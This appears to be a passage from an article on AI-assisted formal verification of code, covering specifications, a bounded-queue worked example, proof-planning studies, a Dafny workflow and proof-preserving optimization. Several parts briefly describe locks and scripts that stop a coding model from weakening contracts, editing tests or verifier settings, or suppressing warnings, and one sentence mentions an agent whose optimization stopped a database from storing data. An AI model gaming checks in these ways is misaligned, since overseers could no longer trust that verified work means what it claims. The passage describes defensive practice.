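The second test is to compile the code, preferably in a sandbox, because Lean code can run commands on the computer and could in theory delete files. Compiling can require a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer quickly ran out. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, which compiled the code. Once the code compiles, anyone can list the axioms and run a second checker.

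### How the gaps compare with those of unverified code

Unverified programs have most of these problems too. Their tests can reflect a misunderstanding of what users want, and the programs also depend on a compiler, operating system and processor. Verification adds some things to trust, such as the proof checker's kernel and the formal model, but people no longer have to trust the code that the proof covers.

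*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into Lean, puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements in one short file. The proofs can run to more than 100,000 lines, but readers only need to compare that file with the paper to know what the proofs establish.

Tools can automate part of the remaining checking. Vempaty and colleagues' test for a postcondition that refers to a named specification takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. A verifier can try to prove that a precondition is impossible or a postcondition always true, which catches the most obvious vacuous specifications. Running the postcondition on wrong outputs works fairly well for subtler ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues weakened 415 postconditions that had matched their references, and testing them on sample outputs exposed 334 of the changes (80%). Most of the other changes were missed because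 the removed part was not needed to reject any wrong output in the sample.

Attempting a proof can reveal a bad specification. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites studies of industrial projects in which a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts were errors in the specification. The developers of seL4 had to revise their specification many times before it matched the behavior they intended. Proof attempts are best at exposing specifications that demand too much or contradict themselves, because those block the proof. The specification for the empty sorting method above doesn't block the proof, so someone has to notice that it never mentions the input.

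## Dividing the work between types, tests, proofs and people

For verified code, the results so far favor settling the types and specification before the model starts, having a person read both, and letting the model change only the code and proof.

### A bounded queue, from requirement to release

Suppose a web service sometimes receives jobs faster than it can process them. It needs a queue that holds at most 1,000 jobs and returns them in the order they arrived. Someone also has to decide what happens when a job arrives and the queue is full. The queue could refuse the new job, make the sender wait or discard the oldest job, and programmers call all three designs bounded queues. If nobody decides, the model will pick one, and a proof about the wrong one has little value. Here the service's owner decides that a full queue should refuse new jobs.

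The types come next. In Rust they could be:

```rust
pub fn new(capacity: NonZeroUsize) -> Queue
pub fn push(&mut self, job: Job) -> Result<(), Job>
pub fn pop(&mut self) -> Option<Job>
```

`NonZeroUsize` rules out a queue with zero capacity. `push` takes ownership of the job, so the sender can't also run it unless the program explicitly copies it. If the queue is full, `push` returns the job as an error, and the compiler warns if a caller ignores the result. Neither operation has a precondition that unverified code could violate, unlike the binary search that needed a sorted vector.

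A `push` that refuses every job also has this type, and so does one that accepts jobs and deletes them. The specification has to exclude both. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification. For the queue, a few lines about lists are enough, written here in Haskell:

```haskell
push cap x q
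  | length q < cap = Just (q ++ [x])
  | otherwise      = Nothing

pop []     = Nothing
pop (x:xs) = Just (x, xs)
```

The real queue would be a ring buffer, an array whose last slot is followed by its first. If a ring buffer with slots 0 to 3 holds two jobs starting at slot 3, the jobs are in slots 3 and 0, and the next job goes into slot 1. The proof must show that the ring buffer always holds the same jobs as the list, in the same order, and returns the same results.

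A person should read the types and the list program to check what behavior they allow. When `push` returns `Nothing`, the list stays unchanged. If the specification required only that a full queue return the new job, a `push` that returned the job and then emptied the queue would satisfy it.

Some requirements belong in neither the types nor the proof:

| Requirement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
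| The capacity is at least 1 | Type |
| The sender gets a refused job back | Type for the possibility, specification for when it happens |
| Jobs leave in order, and none disappears or appears twice | Specification |
| Adding a job is fast | Benchmark |
| 1,000 places are enough at busy times | Test with realistic traffic |
| The sender handles refused jobs sensibly | Test of the whole service |
| Waiting jobs may disappear when the server restarts | Decision by a person |

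Tests of the queue itself are still useful, because they find most mistakes before anyone attempts a proof. A random test that pushes or pops with equal probability needs about a million calls, on average, to fill a queue with capacity 1,000, but only about 12 to fill one with capacity 3. A tester can also try all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and pops on the small queue and compare each result with the list program.

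The model may then change anything behind the three signatures, including the array, the invariant and the lemmas, but not the signatures themselves, the list program, the tests or the verifier's settings. A script can reject edits to these four, just as hooks can block attempts to suppress warnings.

If several threads share the queue, a lock around each call keeps the proof useful because only one call runs at a time. A queue without locks may be faster but needs a different specification, so the service's owner should first find out whether the lock is too slow. Tolmach and Klaus use a concurrent queue to show how much people must decide before proving anything. People have to choose which property to prove, such as memory safety, order of arrival or linearizability (each call appears to happen at a single instant). They also have to decide which operations are indivisible, how the processor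 orders memory accesses, whether memory can run out, and whether code that the queue calls can call the queue again.

### Planning the code and the proof together

The layout of the ring buffer affects the proof. If the buffer stores the positions of the oldest job and the next free slot, the two positions are equal both when the queue is empty and when it is full. The code needs an extra rule to tell these apart, and much of the proof deals with that rule. If the buffer instead stores the oldest job's position and the number of jobs, one formula covers every case.

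Li and colleagues tested whether models do better when they consider such differences first. Before writing Lean code, their agent proposes several plans. Each plan describes how the code divides the problem, which library functions it uses, and which invariants and lemmas the proof needs. The agent rejects plans whose proof wouldn't work and chooses the one that seems easiest to prove. If it later needs an invariant or algorithm that isn't in the plan, it returns to planning.

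They compared this method with an agent given no strategy and another told to write the code before the proof. Joint planning solved the most tasks for all four models on all three benchmarks, beating the better alternative by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points.

Any kind of planning might have helped, so they also had Claude Opus 4.7 plan the code but forbade it to consider the proof at that stage. The table gives the share of tasks that Opus 4.7 solved.

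| | VERINA | AlgoVeri | Lean4Commit0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 68.8% | 39.0% | 13.9% |
| Code, then proof | 68.3% | 40.3% | 17.6% |
| Plan for the code only | 69.8% | 44.8% | 13.9% |
| Joint plan | 74.6% | 48.1% | 22.2% |

Planning only the code made results worse on Lean4Commit0, where some theorems connect several functions. Li and colleagues suggest that functions that are reasonable on their own may be hard to connect in a proof. On the most expensive quarter of tasks, joint planning also cut costs by 3% to 40% and time by 3% to 37%, compared with the better alternative.

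Each method had only one run per task, and on Lean4Commit0 joint planning led by only five or six libraries out of 108, depending on the model. Chance could explain a gap that small, but it is less likely to explain a lead in all twelve comparisons. On VERINA, Li and colleagues attributed only 4 of Opus 4.7's 48 failures to an inadequate plan, so most of the remaining difficulty was in carrying out the plan.

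### Choosing a program that is easy to verify

Langley wrote a Zstandard decompressor in Lean and asked several models to prove that its decoding table was well formed. One of the properties was that, for every symbol that can occur and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. The models succeeded in about 20 minutes, but first had to rewrite the table-building code because Langley had used an imperative style that Lean's proof tools handle less well.

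*Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) measured how much such choices matter, using 73 LeetCode tasks and Why3, a verifier that, like Dafny, sends proof obligations to automatic solvers. For each task, GPT-5.5 wrote one specification for arrays and another for lists, which later steps could not change. GPT-5.4 then wrote a recursive program and a loop for each specification. Each of the 292 programs passed 20 tests before GPT-5.5 tried to prove it correct. GPT-5.5 could make up to two repairs after its first attempt.

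| Version (73 of each) | Verified at first | Verified after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive, arrays | 28 | 44 |
| Recursive, lists | 30 | 40 |
| Loop, arrays | 21 | 35 |
| Loop, lists | 17 | 35 |

Altogether, 58% of the recursive programs and 48% of the loops passed verification. Yu and Martins explain that many specifications are recursive too, so the proof can follow the recursive calls, while a loop needs an invariant that summarizes everything it has done so far. Of the 138 unverified programs, 62 had only one unproved goal left. Yu and Martins finished one of these proofs by adding lemmas by hand, without changing the code that runs.

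At least one of the four versions passed verification for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style. Some of this gain may come from having four programs instead of one. The benchmark also includes only tasks that involve whole numbers, arrays and lists and for which GPT-5.5 had written acceptable specifications, so the percentages would probably be lower on ordinary software.

Recursion is the usual way to repeat a step in Haskell, so this gives functional code a modest advantage. A Rust programmer can also get this advantage by asking for a simple recursive version first and a faster one later. But the easiest program to verify may be too slow. For example, a search that checks every element is simpler to prove correct than a binary search.

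### From a published algorithm to verified Dafny

In November 2026, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, described a workflow that starts from an algorithm in a research paper. Claude Code does most of the work, using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5:

1. Claude rewrites the algorithm as pseudocode, lists anything ambiguous, and writes a contract of preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews all of this, and a tool then locks the contract.
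2. Other tools generate a Dafny version and a Python version, and Claude tests the Python version on random inputs.
3. Claude proposes invariants and tests them in Python before trying to prove them.
4. Claude writes the proof, gets Dafny to verify each obligation separately, and then works on the file until Dafny verifies it as a whole.
5. The repository keeps the proof and a record of what worked, for use with later algorithms.

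The lock also covers every definition the contract uses. Otherwise the model could weaken the contract without editing it, for example by changing what "connected" means. Other checks ensure that Claude adds only ghost code to the generated program and uses no axioms or `assume` statements.

The invariant tests can show that an invariant is too weak even if it is true in every run. One example is the invariant "r is never negative" in Hoare's division program. When the program divides 7 by 2, it reaches r = 3 and q = 2. The tool changes q to 5, which the invariant allows, and runs the next pass. The loop ends with r = 1 and q = 6, but 1 + 2 × 6 is 13, not 7. Claude can then look for a stronger invariant before spending time on a proof.

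Wesselink and colleagues found that the mathematics was often easier than limiting the facts the solver had to consider. In the proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyzes the paths through a graph, the solver timed out on 36 proof obligations. Claude hid most of the definitions and used lemmas to supply only the facts each step needed. This removed all the timeouts and reduced the solver's work from about 2.1 billion units to 144 million.

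The workflow has produced verified versions of 37 algorithms, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and over 2,300 lemmas. Nineteen of them went from the first saved version of the pseudocode to the first successful verification in a day or less. The slowest took 123 days, including long periods without progress. The largest, which tests whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points, took 14 days and almost 10,000 lines. The researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it.

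At first, the human supervisors suggested proof techniques, changed the strategy when Claude got stuck and rebuilt parts of the workflow. Later they mostly monitored progress. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up points in a graph, the human only chose the problem and watched, although Claude could consult an existing proof in Isabelle. On a harder algorithm that is still unfinished, Claude kept repeating itself until a discussion with the supervisor led to the idea of graphing which lemmas depend on which. Claude drew the graph, worked up from the bottom and made much better progress.

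The supervisors still had to review the contracts, and a mistake in one could invalidate a whole proof. The algorithms are famous, so Claude had probably seen them in training. Nobody compared the workflow with people working alone, and it has not yet been tried on existing programs, whose intended behavior may not be written down.

### Optimizing code under a fixed theorem

Once a theorem and its definitions are fixed, a model can rewrite the code underneath as often as it likes. For the compression program lean-zip, Claude first wrote a readable version and proved that, for any data smaller than 1 GB and any compression level,

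decompress (compress data) = data

De Moura calls the 1 GB limit an artifact of the proof. The AI used "fuel", a counter that guarantees a computation ends, and the limit ensures that the fuel doesn't run out.

The next step was a faster version with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. If a fast compressor always gives the same output as the simple one, the theorem carries over:

decompress (fast data) = decompress (simple data) = data

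A reviewer therefore doesn't have to understand how the fast version works. Lorica points out that an optimization has to pass both the proof, which checks behavior, and a benchmark, which checks speed. The benchmark should also measure output size, which the theorem doesn't limit. De Moura told Lorica that proofs let AI try optimizations that engineers might otherwise avoid. A theorem about arbitrary values would have blocked the change that made an agent's database stop storing data.

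Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, applied the same method to FizzBuzz, a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3 and "Buzz" multiples of 5. Programmers have competed for years to print the sequence as fast as possible. Gopinathan's agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code and a Lean theorem that covers every byte printed. The program reached about 336 GB per second. The fastest recorded human program had reached 224 GB per second on an older processor, and Gopinathan reports that the new program was also faster when both ran on the same machine.

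Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library by maintainers of widely used ones, applies the idea to more serious code. Models wrote all the assembly for six instruction sets and proved that it matches Lean specifications and that its running time doesn't reveal secret keys. Models also wrote the specifications of the algorithms and processors. People reviewed those specifications, but they don't need to review the assembly or the proofs. The maintainers still call the library an experiment.

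### Whether verification will become routine

De Moura expects proofs to speed up AI coding. Models already produce code faster than people can review it, and in fields like aviation and medical devices, certification can take years. If a model can supply a proof with the code, much of that checking could become automatic. De Moura also argues that a specification is usually easier to write than an optimized program, and that verified components can be combined without rediscovering their hidden assumptions. He cites lean-zip, which a general-purpose model wrote with little human guidance. He acknowledges that a database or distributed system would be harder.

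Tolmach and Klaus agree that AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but they consider specification and modeling the bottleneck, because a proof checker can't detect mistakes in either. They prefer to translate code with fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. A safeguard that takes less work is to run the formal model and the original program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

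De Moura also expects specifications to become the core of engineering, so the disagreement is about how much effort they will take, which depends on the program. A few lines specify the queue, one equation states lean-zip's main property, and cryptographic algorithms have published standards. But CPython had no precise specification, and an online shop's requirements may change every month.

Others doubt that verification can reach large programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort grows with the square of the program's size. Its starting point is seL4, with about 10,000 lines and 20 person-years of proof work:

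person-years = 20 × (lines / 10,000)²

A program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. The essay assumes that no one would spend more than 7,500 person-years, an estimate of what it took to write the Linux kernel. With a tenfold speed-up, that limits programs to around 600,000 lines, which the essay rounds down to 500,000. Because the effort grows with the square of the program's length, a hundredfold speed-up makes the largest feasible program only ten times bigger.

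The formula is based on one project, and the essay bases its expected speed-up of three to ten times on evidence from before the large proofs of 2026. The square may not apply to every program either. If components interact only through short specifications like the queue's, verifying ten of them should take about ten times as much work as verifying one. The formula is more plausible for a program whose parts all depend on one another, such as an operating-system kernel.

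The essay's points about adoption don't depend on the formula. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified library for secure internet connections, but few programs use it. Its functions differ from those of the popular OpenSSL, so applications would have to be rewritten to use it. Code style caused problems when Mozilla adopted verified cryptography in Firefox. Models could help with both problems, and could repair proofs when the code changes. They can't make a cautious organization replace software that works, or decide who should fund verification when a few maintainers do the work and everyone benefits.

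### When a full proof is not worth its cost

Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean, almost entirely by Claude Code. The site has proofs for only a few properties and relies on tests for the rest. Many of the remaining risks come from parts that Lean can't verify, such as the C libraries the site uses. New versions of Lean also come out every month and often break its young libraries.

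A full proof would not be worth the effort for most of such a website. Nobody can state precisely when a page looks right, the requirements change often, and users quickly notice most mistakes, which are easy to fix. The login rules may be worth proving correct, because an error there could expose private data without anyone noticing. For a payment system, Lorica suggests specifying that no transaction is charged twice.

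A specification can also help a team that never finishes a proof. Lorica advises starting with AI-assisted searches for bugs and adding guarantees gradually. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an executable formal model can serve as a reference for tests. If only one internal service uses the queue, comparing it with the list program may be enough. If thousands of programs will use it, or a model will keep optimizing it, the proof is much more likely to be worth the effort.
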